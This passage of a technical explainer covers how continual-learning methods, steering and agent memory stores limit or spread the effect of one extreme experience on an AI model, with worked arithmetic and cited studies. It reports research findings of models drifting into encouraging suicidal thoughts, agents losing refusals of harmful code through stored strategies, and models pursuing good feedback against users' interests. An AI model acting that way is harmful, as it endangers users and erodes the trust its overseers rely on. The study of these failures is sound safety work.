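The estimate then moves by 600/(1 + λF) minutes, which is 120 if λF is 4 and 6 if λF is 99. Without the penalty, it would move by 600. Solving for the minimum makes the penalty take effect from the start, because the calculation includes the penalty's pull at the point where the estimate ends up. The shift is still proportional to the error, though, so a large enough outlier can move the estimate any distance. In a large network, getting close to this minimum would also take many small steps on the same example.

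Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on scrambled images of handwritten digits and on ten Atari games in rotation. The game-playing system learned several games with EWC, but never more than one at a time with plain training. The EWC system recalculated F whenever the game changed, and protected a game only after 20 million frames of play. A stream of conversations has no such clear boundaries, so the designer has to decide when to move the anchor, and setting it just after the snowstorm would protect the wrong estimate.

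### Replaying old examples

Mixing old examples into each batch can protect established behaviour because their gradients can offset the new example's, but an extreme outlier can still outweigh them. If an outlier has a gradient of 1,000 and the other 99 examples in the batch are old ones with gradients of 1 in the opposite direction, the outlier accounts for 91% of the total gradient magnitude, and the average points in its direction. Cancelling it would take 1,000 such old examples.

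Even a gradient of 1 may be too high an estimate for the old examples. A model that already answers them correctly has gradients close to zero on them, so at first they do little to counter the outlier beyond diluting it in a larger batch. Once the outlier has made some old answers wrong, the errors on those examples produce gradients that move the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Replay therefore mostly repairs damage quickly. It can also do harm if the store contains the outlier, as prioritized replay showed.

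A language model can generate its own examples of old tasks, so it doesn't need a store of old data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Replaying these examples during training prevented any forgetting, whereas accuracy on the old tasks collapsed without them.

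They then taught Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, using about 200,000 examples. To get replay data, they gave the original model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced openings such as the title of a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and updated models' predictions on this text. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The penalty removed almost all the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

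Ordinary training on replayed text was less reliable than the KL penalty. When Marek and colleagues replaced the model's own text with another model's training data, ordinary training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay, while the KL penalty worked as well as before.

The KL penalty has the same weakness as EWC. The two models are identical at the first update, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero. Replay allowed faster training, because a high learning rate that would normally have caused heavy forgetting caused little. This is encouraging, but those runs took many steps on ordinary data, and each step could correct some of the damage from the one before.

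Replay also requires spare capacity in the model. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had so little left that it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind with far less training had enough capacity for both.

The choice of text probably matters a great deal for dispositions. Stories and medical abstracts contain few refusals, and Marek and colleagues tested knowledge rather than safety. An assistant that needs to keep refusing harmful requests should probably replay conversations in which it refuses. A few might be enough, because Zhang, He and colleagues restored lost refusals with about ten updates on one exchange. The frozen copy also has to predate any damage, or training on its text will reintroduce that damage.

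### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Since damage comes from overlap between gradients, one could remove the overlap before taking the step. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, keeps a few examples from each old task. Before each update, it computes their gradients and checks the dot products with the new gradient, g. If none is negative, the update goes ahead. If some are negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that has no negative dot product with any old gradient. With one old task, that vector is

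g − (g · g_old)/(g_old · g_old) × g_old

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) is stricter. It stores the gradients of the network's old predictions, instead of its old errors, and removes every part of the new gradient that lies along them (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019, *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*).

The difference between GEM and OGD matters for anything the model has learned well. In the earlier two-weight model, the gradient of the old error was zero, so GEM would find no conflict and would let the outlier (3, 4) change the old answer from 1 to −0.5. OGD uses the gradient of the old prediction, which is (1, 0), so it would cut the outlier's gradient from (150, 200) to (0, 200) and the old answer would remain 1. The model would learn a little less from the outlier, leaving an error of 42 instead of 37.5.

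In this linear model, OGD's protection holds for a step of any length, but in a network with several layers it holds only for short steps. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in a row, both equal to 1, so an input of 1 gives an answer of 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the answer almost unchanged, so OGD allows a step in that direction. A change of 0.1 gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, an error of 0.01. A change of 10 gives 11 × (−9) = −99, an error of 100, which is 10,000 times as large for a step 100 times as long.

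Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that GEM assumes the loss is roughly linear over the step. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) likewise derives GEM's guarantee from an expansion that requires a small learning rate. Farajtabar and colleagues saw this limitation in practice, as OGD got worse when they raised the learning rate.

Projection may leave most of an outlier's huge gradient intact if a model has billions of parameters and orthogonal gradient descent protects only a few hundred directions. Clipping therefore works well with projection, because it can keep the step short enough for the projection to be accurate.

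Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five sets of digit images in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently, then tested it on the first set. A-GEM is a version of GEM that uses less computation by treating all the old tasks as one.

| Training method | Accuracy on the first set after learning all five |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 60.6% |
| EWC | 64.5% |
| OGD | 79.5% |
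| A-GEM | 85.5% |
| Training on all the sets together | 93.2% |

OGD stored 200 gradients per task. Each gradient has one number for every parameter, so in a large language model they would take up as much space as 200 copies of the model. GEM stores examples instead but has to compute old gradients at every update. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests on digits, this raised the training time from 11 seconds to 77 for one sequence of tasks and to 135 for another. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports disappointing results for GEM and suggests that GEM wastes its stored examples by using them only to limit updates, not for training.

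### Staying close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the best predictor of forgetting they found across training methods was the KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured on the new task. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% in the image network. This fits Speck and Shepard's finding that two models' weights can end up far apart while the models predict new text about equally well.

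"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" found that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's existing abilities than supervised training, which teaches a model to copy given answers. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their other abilities, while the supervised ones lost a good deal. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

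Reinforcement learning seems to preserve old abilities here because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on answers from other sources preserved them less well, even when it also penalised wrong answers. In the image network, supervised training caused the least forgetting of all when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already predicted.

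On-policy training should give some protection against an extreme target. Suppose an outlier contains an answer that the model would write once in a million attempts. Supervised training on it pushes the model towards that answer at nearly full strength. An on-policy system would almost never produce the answer, so training would rarely reinforce it. This reasoning doesn't extend to an extreme reward, because the reward multiplies the gradient. Shenfeld and colleagues used only right-or-wrong rewards, so they didn't test this. On-policy training also doesn't prevent steady drift, since Composer learned to make invalid tool calls from its own behaviour.

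In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead select which examples to train on. Their method runs through the whole dataset once to measure each example's gradient, then keeps the examples whose gradients have the most common sizes. This discards examples with unusually large gradients, which they regard as often noisy or confusing. The method comes closer than the others to removing outliers, but a system that learns from a live stream can't make a preliminary pass through data it hasn't received.

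A designer can also directly penalize distance from the original model, measured in either its weights or its predictions. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean. They measured how much each method reduced the model's forgetting of English and code, and how much it changed what the model learned about Korean.

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
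|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty on distance in the weights | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Penalty ten times as strong | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| KL penalty on predictions | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| Smaller updates to rarely used output weights | 69.5% | +0.4% |

Han and colleagues' KL penalty prevented nearly all the forgetting because it prevented nearly all the learning. Marek and colleagues had much better results, likely because they penalized changes in the model's predictions on text like its original training data. Han and colleagues used no old data, so their penalty probably applied to the Korean text, where it would oppose the changes the model was supposed to make.

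Neither kind of penalty would restrain a large first step, for the same reason as EWC.

### Tokens that the new data never use

The last row of the table is Han and colleagues' own remedy, published in October 2026. Every token in a language model's vocabulary has an output embedding, a row of weights in the final layer that helps determine how likely the model is to write that token. When the model trains on Korean text, an English word is never the right answer, so training pushes its probability down slightly at every position.

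These gradients are tiny, but they all tend in the same direction, so Adam scales them up to steps of nearly full size. Over millions of tokens, the output weights for English words drift far from their original values. Han and colleagues froze the output weights with the smallest gradients, which reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models without reducing learning.

Their remedy changes one number. Adam's full formula adds a small constant, ε, to the divisor:

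step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

The constant is normally 0.00000001, too small to matter for most parameters. Han and colleagues raised it to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only. Each update then moves a typical weight in those embeddings less than a thousandth as far as before, while weights with large gradients are slowed less. Across eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven. The smallest model lost much of its old ability at its best learning rate for Korean, and the change made that loss worse, though it worked well at lower rates.

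The remedy works only for one kind of forgetting. When the new data were English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary, it removed at most 14.6% of the forgetting, because most of the damage was in other layers. It also must be applied during training. Han and colleagues tried to repair the drifted rows afterwards and recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten.

A single outlier is a different problem from slow drift, but the formula can roughly estimate its effect. Suppose an output weight's gradient is usually 0.00000005, and an outlier makes it 1,000 times larger for one update. With Adam's normal constant, the outlier moves the weight by about 31 normal steps in total. With the higher constant, it moves the weight by about half a step. But if the outlier makes the gradient a million times larger, the weight moves about 30 steps even with the higher constant. Such jumps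 are possible when a rare token is the right answer. If the model gave that token a one-in-a-million chance, the gradient for the token's row of output weights at that position is about a million times larger than usual, before any averaging over the batch.

### Changing only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit which parameters an example can change. They replaced one block of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots. Each token reads only a few dozen of these slots. To learn something new, the system updates 500 slots and leaves all other parameters unchanged.

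Choosing those slots well is important, because some of them help with grammar or other general tasks. The system scores each slot by how often the new batch reads it and how rarely ordinary text does:

score = share of the batch's reads × log((B + 1)/(b + 1))

B is the number of batches in a reference set of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that every reference batch uses scores zero, however often the new example reads it. A slot that accounts for 1% of the new example's reads but is used in only nine reference batches scores about 0.046.

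Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts one at a time, filling each batch with 64 rewordings of a single fact. Its score on unrelated questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With sparse memory, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

This test is closer to an online system than most tests of forgetting, since each update concerned only one fact. But the facts were ordinary, such as the name of the cat in a television comedy. The method limits which weights an update can change, but not how much it can change them. Lin and colleagues got less forgetting when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, but its steps grow in proportion to the gradient, so an extreme example could write very large values into its 500 slots. The damage should mostly be limited to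 inputs that read those slots, which ordinary text rarely does.

Most existing models have no such memory. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, show how to add one to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and report little forgetting as it learns new facts. Their method chooses slots by giving priority to surprising tokens. This makes sense for learning new facts, but an outlier is also surprising, so the method would readily give it its own slots.

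### Holding a character in place

Preventative steering is one of two methods that target dispositions directly, using directions in a model's activations. The developer adds the direction for an unwanted trait, called its persona vector, to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

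Suppose a frank model scores 1 along the flattery direction, and the training answers match a score of 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model scored 5 by itself. If the developer adds 4 to the score during training, the model already fits the flattering answers, so training doesn't change the weights. When the developer removes the 4, the model scores 1 again.

Adding a flattery vector during training works from the first update, because it shrinks the error that produces the gradient. A penalty that pulls the weights back to their old values has no effect until they have moved. But the developer has to choose the vector's trait and strength in advance. If one bizarre conversation calls for a flattery score of 41 and the vector adds 4, it covers only about a tenth of the gap, and training still changes the weights to make up the rest. If the conversation teaches dishonesty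 instead, a flattery vector may not help at all.

Anthropic researchers introduced preventative steering in 2025 and reported that it limited unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. However, the method could cause problems with harmless data. If the training answers are frank and the developer still adds a flattery vector, the model looks too flattering during training, and its weights may learn to compensate. The model could then be blunter than before once the developer removes the vector. A LessWrong post, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, examines side effects on harmless data and tests the method while a model learns 1,000 new facts. All of these experiments train on many examples, so they give little evidence about the effect of a single extreme one.

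Activation capping is applied while a model is in use and does not change its weights. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the average activations across the characters from the average during the model's normal assistant behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how far the model is from its usual character.

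Capping sets a floor, τ, on the model's position along this axis. If a is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and h is the current activation, then

h_new = h + max(0, τ − h · a) × a

With a floor of 5, an activation at 7 stays there and one at 2 moves up to 5. The floor is the 25th percentile of the positions in a set of sample conversations.

In one test, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful or bizarre answers less common in such conversations, and under attacks that ask the model to adopt a persona, without reducing its abilities. The model's weights never changed, so although the conversations were extreme, the tests did not cover extreme updates.

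A cap could still hold the model near its normal position on the axis after a bad weight update, however large. It could not repair a model that had stopped writing coherent text, and it might miss one that had learned to lie in a calm, helpful tone. The cap's floor also depends on measurements of the model before the update. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set from English conversations don't carry over to other languages, even in the same model. A system whose weights change several times a day would need repeated checks that the axis and the floor still fit.

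## Personality and memory stored outside the model's main weights

A designer can also leave the main weights unchanged and keep what the system learns in a separate store, such as a fast-weight memory, a file of notes or a table of trait scores. An extreme experience can still change the system's behaviour, because the model's answers depend on what is in that store.

### One write to a fast-weight memory

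The simplest fast-weight memory is a single matrix, W. As in the layer that ROME edits, multiplying W by a key retrieves a value. But here the model writes to the matrix constantly, producing a new key, k, and a new value, v, for each token it reads. Many of these models use the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960:

W_new = W + β × (v − Wk)kᵀ

The bracketed term is the difference between the new value and the value already stored under that key, and β is the write strength. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), the model sets β between 0 and 1 for each write.

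If the key k has length 1 and β is 1, then W_new k = v, so a single write completely replaces the old value. The value retrieved for any other key q changes by (v − Wk) × (k · q), the difference between the new and old values times the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose a delivery memory has the key (1, 0) for a pizzeria and (0.6, 0.8) for a noodle bar. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. With W = (30, 15), the memory returns 30 minutes for each restaurant. Then a noodle order gets stuck in the snowstorm and takes 630 minutes. This is 600 minutes more than the memory returned, so the write adds 600 × (0.6, 0.8) = (360, 480) to W.

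| | Pizzeria | Noodle bar |
|---|---|---|
| Before the storm | 30 | 30 |
| After the late noodle order | 390 | 630 |
| If the next order is a normal pizza order | 30 | 414 |
| If the next order is a normal noodle order | 30 | 30 |

The pizzeria's estimate rises by 360 minutes, 0.6 of the gap, though none of its orders was late. One normal noodle order then fully corrects both estimates, whereas the original delivery app needed 39 normal orders to recover. A normal pizza order fully corrects the pizzeria's estimate but only partly corrects the noodle bar's.

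Overlap between keys is hard to avoid. If each key is a list of d numbers, at most d keys can be at right angles to one another, and a long document has far more tokens than that. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) proposes a rule under which two memories interfere only if both their keys and their values overlap.

An older rule adds each new value to the memory without subtracting the one already stored under that key. After writing 30 and then 630 under the same key, the memory returns 660. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) explains that such a memory has trouble discarding anything.

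The delta rule can also fail to overwrite a value if the key varies. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) stored an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same 128-number key. The score was the retrieved value's similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The delta rule scored 0.999 without noise, 0.738 with moderate noise and 0.128 with heavy noise. The older rule scored about zero at every noise level. A normal event can therefore cleanly erase an outlier only if the model gives both almost the same key.

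Assuming full write strength is also a simplification. In two trained language models with fast-weight layers, Hu found that a typical layer's effective strength was between about 0.001 and 0.04. Under the plain delta rule with a strength of 0.04, the storm would add 24 minutes to the noodle bar's estimate instead of 600, and 17 normal noodle orders would halve that increase. At 0.001, the storm would add only 0.6 minutes, but halving the increase would take 693 orders. These figures are rough because the models rescale the memory's output before comparing it with the target.

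Even small writes matter when there are many. When Hu froze the fast weights of the smaller model, its perplexity on *War and Peace* rose from 12.8 to 54.2. Reversing the direction of every write raised it to about 2,600. The main weights were the same in all tests, so a badly corrupted fast-weight memory can ruin a model's output by itself.

The damage normally ends with the document. Hu reset the memory after every 2,048 tokens, and *ATLAS* (2025) notes that learning typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared. The damage would last longer in a product that saved the fast weights between conversations.

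### Titans writes more when it is surprised

Some systems are designed to let outliers change memory more than ordinary inputs do. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) replace the matrix with a small neural network that keeps training while the model reads. They measure surprise by the gradient of this network's squared error, so the network changes more when its prediction is worse. They drew on human memory, since people tend to remember events that violate their expectations.

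*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google article on this work, gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. The picture would produce a large gradient, marking it for storage. As with prioritized replay, a freak event would get the same priority as a useful surprise.

Titans also carries surprise forward to the next tokens:

push_new = a × push_old − b × gradient

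memory_new = (1 − c) × memory_old + push_new

The model sets a, b and c for each token. The carry-over, a, exists because the text after a striking moment may be important without being surprising itself. If a stays at 0.9, the updates from one outlier add up to ten times the first update, before any forgetting, as in Adam's running average of gradients.

The forgetting rate, c, makes the outlier fade. When c is 0.01, half of the outlier is gone after 69 tokens, but so is half of everything else that was in the memory. The model can also set a to 0 when the subject changes, or set c to 1 to wipe the memory, so how long an outlier lasts depends on how well the model has learned to control these settings. *ATLAS* measures surprise over a window of tokens instead of one at a time, which should make a single odd token have less effect.

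*Titans Revisited* (2025), which reimplements the Titans model, reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the published results hard to reproduce.

### Does Yaad resist outliers?

*It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to extreme tokens. Its framework, MIRAS, describes a sequence model by its memory structure, error function, learning algorithm and way of forgetting. Yaad, one of the models built with MIRAS, uses the Huber loss to limit the error signal.

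In the delivery memory, a threshold of 50 minutes would limit the snowstorm's effect to 50 minutes for the noodle bar and 30 minutes for the pizzeria. But Yaad calculates its threshold from the current input, so an unusual token could raise the limit on its own effect.

Yaad did well on standard tests. With 1.3 billion parameters, it had a perplexity of 15.18 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.71 for DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule, and 18.53 for a standard transformer. Yaad found one fact in a long, distracting text about 93% of the time, while DeltaNet found it 57.9% of the time.

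None of these tests inserted an extreme token to see how much of the memory survived. The closest evidence comes from versions of Yaad with one component changed:

| Version of Yaad | Average score on language tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 53.98 |
| Squared error only, with no Huber limit | 53.04 |
| Threshold that doesn't depend on the input | 52.19 |
| No forgetting | 50.63 |

The Huber limit improved results by less than one point, and using a threshold that did not depend on the input was worse than having no limit. Forgetting mattered much more than the limit on ordinary text.

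The results for Moneta, another MIRAS model, are a good reason not to treat these scores as evidence of robustness. Moneta's loss grows with the cube of the error, so a large error has more influence than it would under squared error. Yet Moneta was about as good as Yaad at finding facts, and better when the distracting text was synthetic noise (98.8% against 94.4% at the longest length). Behrouz and colleagues take this as a sign that Moneta is robust to noise. The two models also forget differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Still, if the more outlier-sensitive loss does equally well on a test, the test probably contains few damaging outliers.

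*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) tests outliers directly by placing them among the examples in a model's prompt. The accuracy of linear-attention transformers, which store their context in a fast-weight matrix, fell sharply once more than half of the examples contained outliers. Standard transformers avoided this drop. Because the drop occurred in prompts with many outliers, it doesn't establish what a single outlier would do.

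### A broken window in Generative Agents

Many AI agents keep their memories as text, which the software adds to the model's prompt when it seems relevant. An influential early example is Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controlled the characters, and each had a growing list of memories.

Suppose one of them runs a café and a stranger smashes the window. The model first rates the event's importance from 1 to 10, where brushing one's teeth is near 1 and a break-up is near 10. The smashed window might get a 9.

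The software decides which memories to retrieve by adding scores for recency, importance and relevance, each scaled from 0 to 1. The recency score falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last retrieved the memory. A week later, another stranger walks in. The table compares the memory of the broken window with a trivial memory from an hour ago. It assumes that the two are equally relevant and, for simplicity, leaves recency unscaled.

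| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken window, a week ago | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| Wiping a table, an hour ago | 0.995 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 1.62 |

The memory of the window would outrank an hour-old trivial memory for more than 17 days. Each time the character retrieves it, its recency returns to the maximum and that period starts again.

In the next stage, reflection, the model draws general conclusions from the character's memories and stores them as new memories. This happens when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. Like clipping, the maximum rating of 10 per event limits a single disaster's contribution to a fifteenth of that threshold.

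But nothing limits the conclusions the model can generate. It might write that strangers are dangerous, which is relevant whenever a new customer arrives, while the broken window is relevant to only a few situations. The café owner might then treat customers coldly, get cold replies and store those too. Deleting the original event would leave the conclusion in place. Park and colleagues tested how believable their characters were, not how far one event could change them.

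### When an agent rewrites its notes

Generative Agents adds new memories to a list, but some agents rewrite their notes to keep them short. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an illustrative example, without measurements, of how repeated summarizing could turn a mild preference into a strong one, until the agent does something the user never wanted. The paper suggests detecting such drift by comparing the current notes with a trusted record of the original facts.

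A single rewrite can also erase much of an agent's memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) reports a case in which a model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step. At one step it collapsed them into a much shorter, less informative summary, and its performance dropped sharply. This was an ordinary rewrite, so abrupt forgetting can happen without an extreme experience. Software that adds or edits individual entries avoids this risk because no single operation replaces the whole file.

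### How much one event changes a character

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of a single experience. The researchers gave 11 language models 100 personas each. Each persona took a standard personality questionnaire, experienced one of 11 major life events, such as divorce or unemployment, wrote a reflection on it, and took the questionnaire again.

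After personas were told about a major event, their scores shifted more than when they only retook the questionnaire, and the shift was still there after three unrelated exchanges. It was usually smaller than the shift in people who have been through the same event. Traits also changed about as often when the event has no known effect on them in humans as when it does, which suggests that much of the shift is a general reaction to being told about a major event.

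The personas also reacted to the events more uniformly than people do, with differences between them a third to a quarter the size of those in human samples. The questionnaire may also be a poor guide to behavior, since changes in its scores matched the personas' choices in practical scenarios only to a limited extent, and the degree of match varied by model.

*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports much larger changes. In AutoGen, a framework for building agents, conscientiousness fell by 16 to 18 points after events such as unemployment, and the paper describes the shifts in AI systems as often more than ten times those in humans. *PTCBENCH* used a different questionnaire and different systems from Wang and colleagues, so its scores aren't comparable with those on their five-point scale. Software built around a model may well amplify the model's reaction, but these two studies don't establish how large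 that reaction normally is.

### Drift through accumulated memory

A long run of stored experience can change even a disposition to refuse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it had learned. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

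The model's weights never changed, so removing the strategies would bring back the original agent. The baseline had no stored text, so some of the drop may come from having a long block of coding advice in the prompt, whatever its content.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though doing so was against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the record showed good feedback for reassurance, and the model told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these records, so the figure does not measure how often misleading memories arise.

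Memories can affect a model's decisions on unrelated tasks. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 105 professional tasks that required choosing settings for a software tool. In one task, the user's memory file mentioned a habit of skimming novels, and the model chose a quick check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Models changed 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse when given five or six memories reflecting a trait such as impatience, compared with 5% to 12% when given neutral memories.

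These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly revised the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When they swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

A small share of biased memories, perhaps only one or two in a set of five or six, could produce nearly the full effect. In Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be impatient or careless, so a stored anecdote can act much like a steering vector.

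Software that manages memories can make this worse. Dabas and colleagues found that three widely used memory systems often stored a preference as a general rule, without its context, so a remark about novels could reach the model as an instruction to work quickly.

Other studies also find that stored text changes how a model reasons and behaves. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored facts about a user shifted models' reasoning on open-ended questions by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, and that further training reduced the effect without removing it. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents in a simulated society. After the simulation restarted, each agent's behaviour followed the history it had received, so what looks like an agent's personality can be stored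 largely in its files.

### Trait and mood scores

Game characters and AI companions can also store personality as numbers. In the colony game *RimWorld*, each event adds a labelled entry to a character's mood, with a fixed size and duration. Eating without a table, for example, lowers mood by 3 points for a day. Language-model companions can use similar scores by putting the current values into the prompt.

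These scores usually have caps, but what the cap limits matters a great deal. Suppose a companion's trust in its user runs from 0 to 1 and has risen to 0.9 over several months. Then the software misreads one message and scores it at −50. If the only cap keeps trust between 0 and 1, that message lowers trust to 0 and erases months of gains. If the software instead limits each message's effect to 0.1, trust falls to 0.8.

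Another way to limit the effect of the bad message is to keep separate scores for mood and trust. For example, mood could range from −1 to 1 and lose a fifth of its value with each conversation, while trust changes by 1% of the current mood each time. The bad message pushes mood down to −1, after which it recovers to −0.8, then −0.64, and reaches about −0.1 after ten conversations. Over the whole recovery, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and stays there because nothing raises it again.

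Ten such messages in ten consecutive conversations would lower trust by 0.14, less than three times as much as one message would. The cap that protects the companion from a single misreading also makes it slow to react to a user who really is abusive. A pull towards a default trust level, like EWC's pull towards old parameters, would speed recovery but also erase changes that should last.

*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) tests personality scores that change with experience under rules that limit each update. Characters' final scores correlated with their starting scores at 0.96 for one trait and 0.99 for another, and characters that started high on a trait stayed in the high group. This suggests that limited updates can preserve the differences between characters. The correlations are weaker evidence about the size of the changes, because they would be perfect even if every character's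 score had fallen by the same amount.

A small change in a score can cause a large change in behaviour. If a companion switches to colder replies whenever trust drops below 0.86, a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 changes every conversation. When a language model reads the score from its prompt, the effect depends on how the model interprets the number, which a cap on score changes doesn't control.

### Seeing, limiting and undoing a change

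The three stores make different parts of the problem easy.

| | Fast-weight memory | Stored text | Trait and mood scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a change | Hard, because individual weights have no clear meaning | Easy to read, but hard to predict its effect | Easy, as each number has a label |
| Limiting a change | Cap the error or the write strength | Cap the length or the number of entries, but not their meaning | Cap the effect of each event |
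| Undoing a change | Clear the memory or restore a saved copy | Delete the entry and everything based on it | Restore the old value or recalculate it from a log |

Scores are the easiest of the three to control but hold the least information. Text can record details that a trust score of 0.85 can't, such as the user's anger about a late refund. This makes text more useful, but it also lets one episode spread into many other entries.

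Tracing those entries requires a record of where each one came from. Generative Agents stores each reflection with links to the memories behind it, so someone who deleted the memory of the broken window could also find the conclusion drawn from it, that strangers are dangerous. An agent that rewrites a single summary has no such links. Its operator would have to restore an earlier copy of the file (a rollback), which would also erase everything useful the agent had learned since.

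Deleting a memory does not undo its effects once they have reached the main weights. Suppose an AI companion's notes wrongly describe a user as hostile, the companion replies coldly for a month, and the developer then trains the next model on those conversations. Correcting the notes will fix the prompt for that user, but the new model will have learned from the cold replies.

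## Telling a freak event from a real change

An online system that ignored every outlier would be unaffected by the snowstorm, but it would also ignore the first slow order after the restaurant moved across town. The two events can look the same at first, but delivery times return to normal after a snowstorm and not after a move.

### One slow order, then another

Suppose freak events affect one order in 100, and a lasting change begins at one order in 1,000. An order that should take 30 minutes takes 60, and either explanation would account for that reading equally well. The odds then depend only on how common each event is:

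freak : change = 1/100 : 1/1,000 = 10 : 1

The next order also takes 60 minutes. If the first delay was a freak event, a second one must have followed it, which has a chance of 1 in 100. If the restaurant has moved, another 60-minute order is almost certain. The odds reverse:

freak : change = 10 × 1/100 : 1 × 1 = 1 : 10

An app that weighted its forecast by these odds would raise it from 30 minutes to 32.7 after the first slow order and to 57.3 after the second. The original app, with its learning rate of 0.1, would raise it to 33 and then to 35.7. Weighting by the odds makes the app respond slightly less to a single slow order and much more to a second one.

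This only works if the designer knows both rates. If lasting changes were ten times rarer, two slow orders would make the odds no better than even. Both explanations also have to fit the reading equally well. A move could easily turn 30 minutes into 60 but is very unlikely to turn it into 630, so the snowstorm order is much stronger evidence of a freak event.

The calculation also assumes that freak events are independent, but a snowstorm delays every order that evening. Suppose instead that after one freak delay, the next order has a 50% chance of another. The table compares two explanations: a lasting change began with the first slow order, or every slow order so far was a freak event.

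| Slow orders in a row | Independent freak events | Clustered freak events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 for freak | 10 to 1 for freak |
| 2 | 10 to 1 for change | 5 to 1 for freak |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 for change | 2.5 to 1 for freak |
| 5 | 10 million to 1 for change | 1.6 to 1 for change |

Three slow orders on one evening can therefore be weaker evidence than two on different days. An assistant learns much less about the world from twenty unusual conversations with one user than from twenty with unrelated users.

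### Change-point detection

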